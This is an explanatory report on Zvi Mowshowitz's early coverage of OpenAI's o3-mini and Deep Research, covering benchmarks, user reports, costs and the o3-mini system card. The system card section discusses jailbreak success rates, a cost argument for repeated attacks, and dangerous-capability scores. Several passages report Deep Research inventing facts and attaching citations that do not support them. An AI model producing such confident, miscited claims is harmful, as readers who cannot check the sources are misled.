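# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's o3-mini and Deep Research, February 2025

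## What did OpenAI release, and how good did Mowshowitz find o3-mini?

On Friday 31 January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On Sunday 2 February it launched Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes a cited report. Deep Research runs on an early version of o3, a larger model than o3-mini, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

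Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covered both within days. He collects reports from users and researchers, mostly on the social network X, and quotes them with his own comments. He also reads each developer's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. He published *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* (2025) on 3 February and *We're in Deep Research* on 4 February, then returned to both products on 6 February in a weekly round-up, *AI #102* (2025). His view of o3-mini therefore rests on a weekend's worth of evidence, and he wrote that he would normally have waited for more reactions.

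Much of the attention in those weeks was on a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 20 January it had released r1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time. A week later, some technology shares had fallen sharply and DeepSeek's app was first in Apple's App Store, Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "we will pull up some releases" (quoted in The Hill, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, 2025).

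OpenAI had already announced o3-mini for late January when it previewed the model in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* (2024), and the company later maintained that it had kept to that schedule. This makes o3-mini less likely to have been a hurried response to DeepSeek's r1, though Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) presented the release as following the DeepSeek frenzy. The influence of r1 is clearer in OpenAI staff's promise to show users a more detailed version of the model's reasoning, as r1 already did. Mowshowitz credited r1 with changing OpenAI's mind about this.

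### Reasoning models and OpenAI's rule for releasing them

OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts. The model learns to write a chain of thought, in which it tries out strategies and corrects mistakes before it answers. Longer chains take more time and cost more money, so OpenAI offered o3-mini with low, medium and high reasoning effort. ChatGPT ran it at medium, and paying subscribers could also choose the high setting, called o3-mini-high. Plus subscribers, at $20 a month, got 150 messages a day with the ordinary version and 50 a week with o3-mini-high, while Pro subscribers, at $200 a month, had no limit on either. Mowshowitz mistakenly took the ordinary version for the low setting, but OpenAI (2025) listed it as medium in the launch post *OpenAI o3-mini*.

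OpenAI's system cards from this period follow its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating dangerous capabilities. The version in force in February 2025 covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each one Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after mitigation. A pre-mitigation model is a research version trained to help even with unsafe requests, so that testers can see what it can do. A post-mitigation model has had the safety training that makes it refuse them. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored High or below. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium overall, so it could deploy the model. That rule no longer applies. In September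 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### A faster, cheaper o1

After reading the system card, Mowshowitz concluded that one could mostly think of o3-mini as "a faster and cheaper version of o1", better in some respects and worse in others. He also repeated OpenAI's warning that o3-mini knew less than o1 outside key domains such as coding.

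Prices and test results support both of his points. Developers paid $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.40 per million of output for o3-mini, against $15 and $60 for o1, a cut of about 93%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o3-mini at high effort got 13.8% right, while o1 got 47% and GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, got 39%. These figures come from *Reasoning in High Gear* (2025), an article by the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, which also reports a much smaller gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects (86.9% for o3-mini against 92.3% for o1). Web search partly made up for the loss of knowledge. o3-mini had it and o1 did not, so in that sense, as Mowshowitz noted, the newer model had the better knowledge.

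On tests of reasoning, o3-mini-high came out slightly ahead of o1. All the scores below are OpenAI's own.

| Test | o1 | o3-mini-high, as listed by Mowshowitz | o3-mini-high, in OpenAI's chart descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 83.3 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions, % correct) | 78 | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1891 | 2130 | 2073 |
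| SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks, % solved) | 48.9 | 49.3 | 48.9 |

The figures in the right-hand column come from short text descriptions that OpenAI attached to the charts in its launch post. They are lower on every line than the ones Mowshowitz took from the charts. Other launch-day coverage is split. Kowatek's *OpenAI launches o3-mini, its latest 'reasoning' model* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, put the lead over o1 at 0.3 percentage points on AIME and reported no lead on GPQA, which fits the lower set. The Decoder (2025) reproduced a chart with 49.3% on SWE-bench, which fits the higher one. OpenAI seems to have circulated two sets of results, and it is not clear why. If the lower set is right, o3-mini-high had a notable lead on only one of the four tests, Codeforces.

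o3-mini did worse at its default setting, medium effort, which free users got. It scored 76.9 on AIME, 76.8 on GPQA and 42.9 on SWE-bench, trailing o1 on all three, and beat o1 only on Codeforces, with 2036. OpenAI still described medium effort as matching o1 in mathematics, coding and science. Mowshowitz printed these numbers without comment. For most people who tried the model that week, "cheaper o1" slightly overstated its quality, but o3-mini was a clear improvement on o1-mini, the model it replaced. OpenAI's outside testers preferred its answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time and found 39% fewer major errors on difficult questions.

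### FrontierMath and WeirdML

Among unofficial benchmarks, Mowshowitz reported a striking jump on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Without tools, o3-mini-high solved 9.2% of them on the first attempt and 20% when given eight attempts. With a Python tool, which lets the model write and run code as it works, its first-attempt score rose to 32%. Mowshowitz relayed a comment from the researcher Quintin Pope, who took the rise as a sign that o3-mini understands well how to use tools.

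The 32% was OpenAI's own figure, which it called provisional. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3-mini-high with its own set-up, the model scored 11%. Epoch's published instructions also give the model a Python tool, so the tool is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Epoch suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and feeds back results), more computing time, or a different set of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run. He described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking, and was fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance from the model.

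Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. This arrangement makes Epoch's 11% the better guide to what subscribers were getting, though it is no evidence that o3-mini trained on the answers.

Even an honest 32% would have been hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), a post by a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, describes trying o3-mini-high on problems from a Hungarian school competition. It did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would. One problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while also making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. The model got this wrong on every try, though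 five pupils in eighth and ninth grade had solved it that December. The medallist's explanation is that FrontierMath answers must be numbers or other short expressions so that a computer can mark them, and such problems tend to reward calculation over the ideas a proof requires. This was one person's experiment in the ordinary chat window, with a few tries per problem, and the medallist conceded that longer reasoning might change the result. Errors in the benchmark are another reason not to rely on the early scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

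WeirdML is the better outside evidence, since its maker, Håvard Ihle, ran the test himself. It gives a model unusual machine-learning tasks, runs the code the model writes, and returns the output and the accuracy on the test data so that the model can try again. Each run allows five submissions and four rounds of feedback, according to *WeirdML Benchmark*. On first submissions alone, o3-mini had a clear lead, mainly because its code crashed only 8% of the time, against 16% for o1 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. After all five submissions it had dropped back to the level of r1, a bit behind o1, because it made much poorer use of the feedback. Mowshowitz quoted Ihle's gut feeling that o1 was more intelligent and o3-mini more consistent at producing working code, along with Ihle's warning that he had little data to support this. The rest of the evidence also points to a small model that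 is well trained in certain skills but less able to recover when its first idea fails.

### What users told him, and what he used himself

Individual users' reports made up much of the rest. McKay Wrigley, a developer, had eight to ten agents that had worked only with o1. He tried two of them with o3-mini, and both worked, much faster and at far lower cost. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, asked o3-mini-high with web search for a short brief on a subject he knew well. He thought the result was at least as good as one from Gemini Deep Research, Google's report-writing agent, and it took about a tenth of the time. Jeffrey Soreff, who keeps a private set of test questions, saw little difference between o3-mini and o3-mini-high. A few days later, in *AI #102*, Mowshowitz added a report from the mathematician Daniel Litt, who got wrong answers to a number of questions but found them better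 and more useful than the wrong answers earlier models had given him. These are single trials, mostly by enthusiasts, and Mowshowitz presented them as early impressions, but the reports are consistent on speed and price.

He then recommended models for different jobs. For important questions, he advised asking three or more models and comparing their answers. He recommended Claude Sonnet for anything that needed neither long reasoning nor the web, including conversation, light brainstorming and going through papers. For hard problems he used o1-pro, a slower and stronger version of o1 for Pro subscribers, which he still considered the most intelligent model available. He recommended o3-mini-high to people who needed a reasoning model and either lacked a Pro subscription or wanted web access, so long as the question did not merit one of their few Deep Research queries. He suggested Deep Research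 for questions that a lot of online reading could help answer, but he was taking its quality on trust, writing "I presume it's very good." He recommended Gemini Deep Research for collecting data from many websites when the task didn't require much intelligence, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for very long inputs. He used r1 for creative writing and when reading the chain of thought was helpful, but almost never wanted to rely on it alone.

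On coding, Mowshowitz relayed the consensus he was hearing from many people, that Claude Sonnet remained the best choice for everyday work, while o3-mini-high or o1-pro did better on tricky problems, on complex programs written in one go, or when the user needed to hear that an idea would not work. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had given all its users access to o3-mini, but its developers still preferred Sonnet for most tasks. In *AI #102* he repeated the advice and added that "reasonable people disagree". The same round-up includes a competing list from a developer known as Sully, who builds AI into software and so has different priorities. Sully favoured o3-mini for agents and strictly formatted output, but kept Claude for coding.

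Mowshowitz's own complaint was that o3-mini could not accept attachments, which he called "a huge handicap". Users could have it search the web at length but could not give it a PDF. Anyone who needed a reasoning model that accepted attachments had to use o1-pro, o1 or r1 instead. OpenAI said at the time that it was working on the feature. On 16 April 2025 it replaced o3-mini in ChatGPT with o3 and o4-mini, which could analyse uploaded files, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*. ChatGPT no longer offers either of those models.

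In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz wrote that he now used o3-mini-high and Flash Thinking for all his reasoning-model needs, a stronger endorsement than anything in his post on the launch. In the same issue, he responded to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called o1-pro the smartest publicly available "knowledge entity" that people had yet created, apart from Deep Research. Mowshowitz replied that this might be true for the kind of economics questions Cowen asks, but that reasoning models had so far been much less suited to the things he himself was curious about, though he still found them very useful.

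### The Reddit session

On the day of the launch, Altman and several colleagues took questions in a Reddit AMA ("ask me anything"). Altman wrote that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, now seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years before. Mowshowitz urged him to write about that properly. He was dismayed that, when the next question asked what OpenAI would do with human-level AI in 2030, Altman spoke of faster scientific discovery as though nothing larger would follow. He objected much more strongly to an answer about openness. A user had asked whether OpenAI would release some model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run a model, and publish some research. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy, though not all his colleagues agreed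 and it was not the top priority. Fortune also reported the exchange, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). Mowshowitz called the answer "catastrophically bad". He argued that using the phrase amounts to urging people to side with whoever will hold power later, which doesn't show that their cause is right. He also thought it would help campaigners attack a policy that OpenAI was bound to continue, because opening its leading models would endanger humanity and national security and ruin the business. He asserted these dangers more than he argued for them. There is also a case for openness, since outside experts can examine how an open model works, as Futurism pointed out in *For Altman's Eyes Only* (2025), and anyone can build products on it. Mowshowitz granted that opening some past models would benefit both OpenAI and the world, so his objection was to opening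 the most capable ones.

OpenAI partly changed course in August 2025, when it released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A year later it was still using the larger one to measure the speed of its own chip, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It has kept its strongest models closed. This approach is close to the compromise Mowshowitz described in February 2025, a little openness "when the coast is clear", which he expected would satisfy none of the committed advocates.

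## How useful did Deep Research look, and how did it differ from Google's version?

To use Deep Research, a user asks for a report in ChatGPT, answers a few clarifying questions, and waits 5 to 30 minutes while the agent works. At launch, only Pro subscribers could use it, up to 100 times a month. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz put its output at about the level of a graduate student intern. He expected a lot of text, most of it accurate, with some real insights buried in unimportant material. He still called this highly useful for people who knew how to use it.

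### How the two products work

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, giving it a web browser and a Python tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The model learned to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when a page gave it reason to. It searches and runs code as part of its chain of thought, reasoning about what it has read before deciding what to look for next. Mowshowitz quoted Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who saw this as the important breakthrough because earlier agents got distracted on long tasks and stopped making progress.

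The journalist Timothy B. Lee described one such search in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (Understanding AI, 2025). A retired architect asked for a building-code checklist for a large educational building. Deep Research found the International Code Council's website, but part of what it needed was behind a paywall. It reasoned that a state government's site might do instead, and found a PDF of the council's standards for schools on the site of Arkansas's education department. It got the minimum number of plumbing fixtures from a Nevada county. In 28 minutes, it used 21 sources to produce a 15,000-word checklist, which the architect thought would have taken him six to eight hours or more.

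Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's method a huge upgrade because, in his account, Gemini Deep Research "searches for sources up front", shows them to the user and then compiles the report. Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), with Google's product manager Aarush Selvan and technical lead Mukund Sridhar, shows that this is only partly right. Gemini first drafts a research plan, which the user can edit, though most people just press start. It explores some parts of the plan in parallel, then uses what it has read to choose its next step. If a search on European food rules turns up certain additives, for example, it may then check how the American regulator treats them. Once the model determines that it has covered the plan, it outlines the report, then writes, criticises and revises a draft.

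Mowshowitz was right that Gemini separated research from writing, but wrong that it picked all its sources at the start. Gemini kept the pages it found in the model's context window, the text a model can take in at once, and used retrieval only when they no longer fitted. Dean Ball wrongly assumed that it stored the pages in a database and queried them afterwards, though he said this was an assumption.

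The two products also used different models. OpenAI's ran on o3, and Google's on a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model. Lee could not tell whether Google's weaker reports came from its more rigid process or its weaker model. In Ball's trial, described in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, o3-mini-high matched Gemini Deep Research in about a tenth of the time. This suggests the model mattered a good deal, but Ball's trial was a single query.

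### The score on Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI's headline result for Deep Research was a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. OpenAI listed o1 at 9.1%, DeepSeek's r1 at 9.4% and o3-mini-high at 13.0%, with the last two scored only on text questions.

Mowshowitz passed on a caveat from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The exam's makers had deliberately chosen questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so models released later look better than they should. This filtering lowers the earlier models' scores because it removes questions they happened to get right and keeps ones they happened to get wrong. A new model of the same ability would score higher because the questions weren't filtered against it.

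Mowshowitz added that the comparison was "not an especially fair fight", since Deep Research had a browser and Python and ran on the full o3. He still thought the jump was quite big. It probably was, but the figure doesn't separate what o3 knew from what it could look up.

Web access creates another problem, called browsing contamination, where a model scores higher because it finds the answers, or hints to them, online. OpenAI ran into this on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing and tool use. The answers had leaked widely, so OpenAI blocked several websites before testing. Deep Research then scored 67.4% on first attempts, compared with a previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention blocking sites for Humanity's Last Exam.

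### What his verdict rested on

Mowshowitz had used Google's version and found it most useful for comparing things to buy. He had not yet paid for the Pro plan that included OpenAI's. "I notice I haven't pulled the trigger yet," he wrote, blaming his backlog, though he thought the delay was a mistake. He judged OpenAI's version from other people's reactions, some of the reports they had published, and his experience with Gemini. His complaint about an "avalanche of slop" was about Gemini, but it seemed to apply to OpenAI's version as well.

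His later posts don't make clear when he first used it. In *AI #102*, two days afterwards, he said that everyone was exploring Deep Research, but again discussed other people's results. By *AI #105*, in late February, he considered it highly useful in practice, even without expert prompting. He thought its work might be worse than a person's but was much cheaper and faster. He got no use out of it in his own work because he already had too much to read. He suspected that this was "still likely a skill issue", and thought that a slightly better version would make a big difference to him. He may have tried it and been disappointed, or he may not have tried it at all. *o3 Turns Pro*, a later post about another slow model, is the first to suggest that he had used it himself, because he compared the experience of waiting for an answer with Deep Research.

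### Good uses

Mowshowitz was most readily convinced that Deep Research was useful for shopping. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was surprised by how many colleagues used it to find products. Mowshowitz thought this would work because shoppers want to know what is available, where and at what price, they can usually wait, and a few invented details do little harm if they check before buying. One user who hated shopping used it to find a wool overcoat, which he bought. The philosopher Seth Lazar, looking for a camera, was also impressed, but noticed that it gave too much weight to old web pages.

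Deep Research was also good at first surveys of a subject. Peter Wildeford, who works at an AI policy institute, found that it did one or two hours of initial desk research in about ten minutes, but he said it would not replace even a research assistant. The economist Kevin Bryan asked it for a paper on the 1890 McKinley tariff and said he had been sent worse ones to referee. When he asked for a theory paper, he got only a slight extension of existing work. Bryan expected academics to receive an "insane" amount of AI-written papers as a result of the tool.

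The best-documented case is Dean Ball's research on regulation, which he described in full in *Knowledge Navigator*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In one query, he asked which existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws could apply to AI in about a dozen states. Deep Research found guidance from a state attorney general, noted the laws it cited, and read the text of those laws, as Ball himself does. In another query, he asked for details of software procurement policies at every cabinet-level federal agency. The answer took about ten minutes. Ball thought the job would have taken him several days of very boring work, so he would probably never have done it. He rated the system "essentially as good as I am at conducting policy research".

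He also caught it falsely claiming, without a citation, that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would have required developers to carry out "impact assessments". Its deference to sources troubled him more. When he asked how common algorithmic discrimination was, it repeated the prevailing view and did not pursue the doubts he had raised in his prompts. He noticed something similar in a report it wrote for another user on economic policy after human-level AI. The report covered basic income, robot taxes and retraining but not whether humans would still control the resources to be redistributed, an omission he blamed mostly on the user's question.

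### What went wrong

The most basic complaint was length. Mowshowitz's example was the average retirement age of American football kickers. A user who wants only that number will get a long report instead, at least by default. Mowshowitz hoped the next version would be much more precise.

Other failures involved outdated or weak information. Colin Fraser asked which player each NBA team would most likely assign to guard LeBron James, and the answer often named players who had left the team. Fraser thought a person would have made sure to get current rosters first. Steve Sokolowski gave Deep Research the complaint from his lawsuit and told it to argue for dismissal, as the other side would. It drew on Reddit and on simplified articles that lawyers publish to attract clients, and it lost track of key parts of the complaint. Its arguments were much better where it worked from case law, and one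 identified a risk that Sokolowski's side already knew about.

Some complaints are hard to reconcile. In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz quoted a commenter who said the tool could not read Reddit or accept uploaded documents, and he agreed these were serious limitations. Sokolowski, however, complained that it had relied on Reddit, and OpenAI's launch post told users they could attach files and spreadsheets. The commenter was reviewing the Pro plan and Deep Research together, and may have run into the limits of a different model.

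A specialist whom Mowshowitz identified only as Ted reported a more serious problem after trying Deep Research on a complex subfield he knew well. He found that about 90% of the output was coherent summary and 10% was total nonsense, and that a non-expert could not have told the two apart. Mowshowitz said this could be both highly useful and highly dangerous, depending on the field and the user. The problem also weakens some of the praise Mowshowitz had collected. One user called the tool excellent for literature "you barely know", but another, Siebe, replied that people in that position cannot judge whether a summary is good.

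Casey Newton reached much the same view in Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*. He asked both products how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of linked social media sites. OpenAI's report was 4,955 words long and explored trade-offs that Google's report, at around 2,000 words, did not cover. He then asked OpenAI's agent how the two products differed, and its answer wrongly stated that Google had launched its version after OpenAI. Google had launched about two months earlier. Newton concluded that the more users already knew, the more useful the tool was.

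### A blind test with 19 readers

Lee's test for Understanding AI is better evidence than most of these reports, because he asked people about their own fields and did not tell them which product wrote each response. He recruited 19 readers of his newsletter, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a middle-school teacher. Each sent him a difficult question, and he sent back one response from OpenAI and one from Google.

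Sixteen of the 19 readers preferred OpenAI's version to Google's. Seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional, and a majority estimated that a person would need at least ten hours to produce comparable work. Four estimated a week. Nobody said that of a Google report, and two thought a person could match Google's in half an hour. The lawyer compared her 8,000-word report favourably with the work of an entry-level attorney. A few readers noticed that the responses left out recent events such as Donald Trump's election, although both products could search the web.

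These results support Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's version as generally stronger but slower than Google's. They are less informative about accuracy, because the readers gave overall impressions and guesses about working time, and Lee did not report checking each claim against its source. Google's responses also tended to be shorter, which may have influenced the ratings. Seven out of 19 is impressive for a product a few weeks old, but most of the experts placed the work below that level.

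### Fifty cents of computing

Altman advertised Deep Research as "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value". A user replied that DeepSeek would do it for five cents. Mowshowitz answered that the difference hardly mattered, because the main burden on the user is working out what to ask, writing the prompt and reading the result.

A 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, which is $20 of time for someone who values it at $30 an hour. The cheaper system saves 45 cents, equal to 54 seconds of that reader's time, or about 225 words. If the more expensive system writes an equally good report that is 3% shorter, the reading time saved is worth more than the extra 45 cents.

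The argument applies only when a person reads the report. Mowshowitz made an exception for anyone who generates reports continuously and feeds them to another model, because computing would then be a large part of the cost. The argument also doesn't show how much one more query is worth to a subscriber. Pro users could not buy extra queries at 50 cents, so each of their 100 might be worth much more than that to them.

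Prices later in the year were of the same order as Altman's figure. In *9 posts tagged "deep-research"* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison records paying $1.10 in October for a run of OpenAI's smaller deep-research model through its developer service. He had earlier calculated that an example from Perplexity, a competitor, cost 53 cents. Neither sum would change the conclusion, and Mowshowitz's own reason for not using Deep Research in late February was the reading it required.

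### Wikipedia and the world's work

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that Deep Research might be the beginning of the end for Wikipedia, and that this would be fine. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. Wikipedia is instantly available, reliable enough to cite, and the same for every reader. Its editors have refined the text and removed what isn't notable, and it is a key part of AI training data. He thought Deep Research was for questions that Wikipedia can't answer because they are too specific or Wikipedia's standards for sources are too strict.

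Brown clarified that models could write articles in advance, for people to store and read like Wikipedia's, rather than answering a fresh query each time someone wanted to read about Abraham Lincoln. Stored articles would be quick to open and the same for everyone, which addresses several of Mowshowitz's points but not reliability. A reference work with Ted's 10% of nonsense would be much worse than Wikipedia. Mowshowitz accepted that AI would eventually write better articles than Wikipedia's, but only once it could do almost any intellectual work, when Wikipedia's fate would be a minor concern.

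Mowshowitz was more relaxed about Altman's "very approximate vibe" that Deep Research could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks. He thought it could probably do 1% with proper use. He would have said the same of o1-pro, or of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a little supporting software, so he did not see this as the milestone Altman did. Respondents to a poll put the share lower, between 0.1% and 1%. None of these estimates was based on a list of tasks, and the answer depends heavily on how much human checking is allowed before a task no longer counts as done by the machine.

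### Later versions and the problem of checking

OpenAI has since fixed some of what early users disliked. In July 2025 it offered deep research with a visual browser as part of the broader ChatGPT agent product. An update in February 2026 addressed the complaints more directly. Users can now restrict searches to sites they trust, which would have helped Sokolowski. They can also connect the tool to outside apps and data sources, which partly helps the researchers who wanted it to read journals they already paid for. And they can follow its progress and interrupt it with new instructions. Nabeel Qureshi had asked for something like this in the first week, because small changes to a prompt had large effects and each mistake meant a long wait.

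None of these changes guarantees that a cited source supports the sentence attached to it. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the model sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell reliable information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. *The Deep Research problem*, by the analyst Benedict Evans, checks one figure in a sample report from OpenAI's product page. The report gave Japan's smartphone market as 69% iPhone and 31% Android, citing two data services. One had not shown that figure for over a year. Evans traced the other back to its original survey, which had almost the reverse, 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey put Android at about 53%. Evans argued that going from 85% to 91% correct would not help him much, since he would still have to check every number. Still, he thought the tool could turn a couple of days' work into a couple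 of hours for an expert able to fix the mistakes.

His check covers one number, so it can't give an error rate. It does show that a reader has to open the source, because the citation alone looked fine. Willison pointed out in February 2025 that following the references exposes most invented claims but not an important fact that the searches never found. He became much more positive as the models improved, and later that year described ChatGPT with GPT-5 Thinking as "shockingly good at search". The $1.10 run in October listed 19 surviving orchestrions (mechanical orchestras), and he had fact-checked one of them.

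## What did the o3-mini system card show, and did Mowshowitz read it correctly?

OpenAI published the o3-mini system card on launch day. It rated the model Medium for persuasion, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought nothing in the card was worrying on its own. He read most of the results correctly, and one more accurately than OpenAI did. His main mistake was to treat the Medium rating for autonomy as nothing new.

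### The evidence behind the ratings

The internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and recommended the ratings. As a precaution, it gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings as the pre-mitigation one.

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3-mini solved 61% of the high-school challenges, 21% of the university ones and 21% of the professional ones. On a slightly older set, o1 had solved 46%, 13% and 13%. OpenAI did not consider this enough of an advance in real-world hacking to justify a Medium rating.

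OpenAI rated the model Medium on biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI thought this risk was limited because such experts already know a lot and novices would still lack the laboratory skills. On a multiple-choice test of specialist practical knowledge, the pre-mitigation model scored 68%, above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus answers (80%). On open-ended questions about failed laboratory procedures, the released model scored 23%, while the median expert scored 42%.

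Ten specialists also held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation model about nuclear and radiological weapons. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and eight High, but reviewers later downgraded all eight. OpenAI used no classified information, which limited what it could test.

Mowshowitz thought o3-mini was a substantial step up from o1 on the long biological questions, but otherwise offered little more than o1's level of capability at a lower price. His reading is about right. Expert judges preferred the pre-mitigation model's answers to o1's on those questions, but o3-mini trailed o1 on virology troubleshooting (53% against 59%) and on expert nuclear knowledge. He did not mention that the released model reliably refused the long biological questions. His larger objection was that OpenAI should have run the same tests on Deep Research.

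### Which version OpenAI tested

Mowshowitz was "very happy" that OpenAI had listed which checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3-mini it tested. Two months earlier, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), he had complained that OpenAI ran many of o1's tests on an earlier, weaker checkpoint without saying so. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had confirmed on X that some of the results came from an earlier version. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model but had received no substantive reply two days later.

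The complaint was fair. OpenAI (2024) named no checkpoints in the original o1 card of 5 December and warned only that exact figures for the model in use might vary slightly. On 19 December, it added the missing details in an updated web version, *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024). It had used a near-final checkpoint for outside red teaming and the dangerous-capability tests, and the released model for the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and bias. The choice of checkpoint may have affected the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, o1 scored 41% in its own card and 48% in o3-mini's, though OpenAI may also have changed the set-up.

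Mowshowitz had therefore been right about the most important tests but wrong to dismiss nearly all of OpenAI's own results. He had also assumed that METR, an outside evaluator, tested the final o1, but it too had tested an earlier checkpoint. In February he repeated that OpenAI had not disclosed the problem, without mentioning that the company had disclosed it two weeks after the launch.

For o3-mini, OpenAI said it had used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and two persuasion tests, and the final model for everything else. This was a clear improvement, but the statement was not quite accurate. Much later in the card, OpenAI notes that o3-mini's best SWE-bench score, 61%, came from a non-final checkpoint. Mowshowitz did not mention this, although the autonomy rating depended on that test.

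### Equal safety at a lower price

OpenAI trained o3-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through written safety rules before it answers. Red teamers then compared the near-final checkpoint with o1 and GPT-4o. They sent all three models prompts that they expected to cause harmful answers, then judged the safety of the unlabeled responses side by side. OpenAI reported that o3-mini and o1 were about even, with o3-mini's win rate at 51.9% on the testers' own ratings, 50.4% on those of other red teamers, and 49.9% on those of an outside company.

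Mowshowitz argued that if the two models were about equally capable, a tie meant o3-mini was at least somewhat worse, because "the same thing cheaper and faster is less safe". This is a good argument for any misuse that benefits from repetition, such as running scams or trying thousands of prompts until one gets past the safety training.

The jailbreak results would have strengthened his case. In January, OpenAI had put the near-final o3-mini checkpoint on the Gray Swan Arena, where users try to make models produce harmful content. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. At launch prices, the same money bought nearly 14 times as many tokens from o3-mini as from o1. If each attempt used the same number of tokens on both models, a fixed budget would buy about 26 times as many successful attacks on o3-mini. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates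 come from human attackers, who are more likely to run out of time than money, and because OpenAI can ban accounts.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in its late-February system card for Deep Research. It argued that a slow, compute-intensive product with low usage limits was poorly suited to mass persuasion, and that anyone planning such a campaign would prefer something cheaper and faster.

Mowshowitz was less accurate about jailbreaks. He wrote that o3-mini's refusal and jailbreak scores matched o1-mini's and GPT-4o's, and thought this explained why Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, had jailbroken o3-mini immediately. o3-mini's scores were close to o1-mini's, and all three models did about equally well in the arena. But on StrongReject, which measures safety against the most effective tenth of known techniques for each prompt, o3-mini scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.37.

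### Overconfidence on ambiguous questions

BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with a clear answer and some ambiguous ones, where the model should answer that it doesn't know. o3-mini got 96% of the clear questions right, slightly more than o1's 93%. On the ambiguous ones it scored 82%, against 96% for o1 and 88% for o1-mini, so it gave unsupported answers to these questions more than four times as often as o1.

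Mowshowitz correctly reported that o3-mini did better than o1-mini on the clear questions and much worse on the ambiguous ones. OpenAI described slight regressions on both, but its table shows a rise from 94% to 96% on the clear questions. OpenAI did not explain the fall on the ambiguous ones. o1-preview had shown the same weakness, scoring only 63% on ambiguous questions.

Mowshowitz was less concerned about bias than about the model acting on a hunch about a situation, or about what a user meant, and then reasoning from there. The BBQ results fit this concern, since 88% of o3-mini's guesses on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype. But they can't show whether the model was also overconfident about other subjects.

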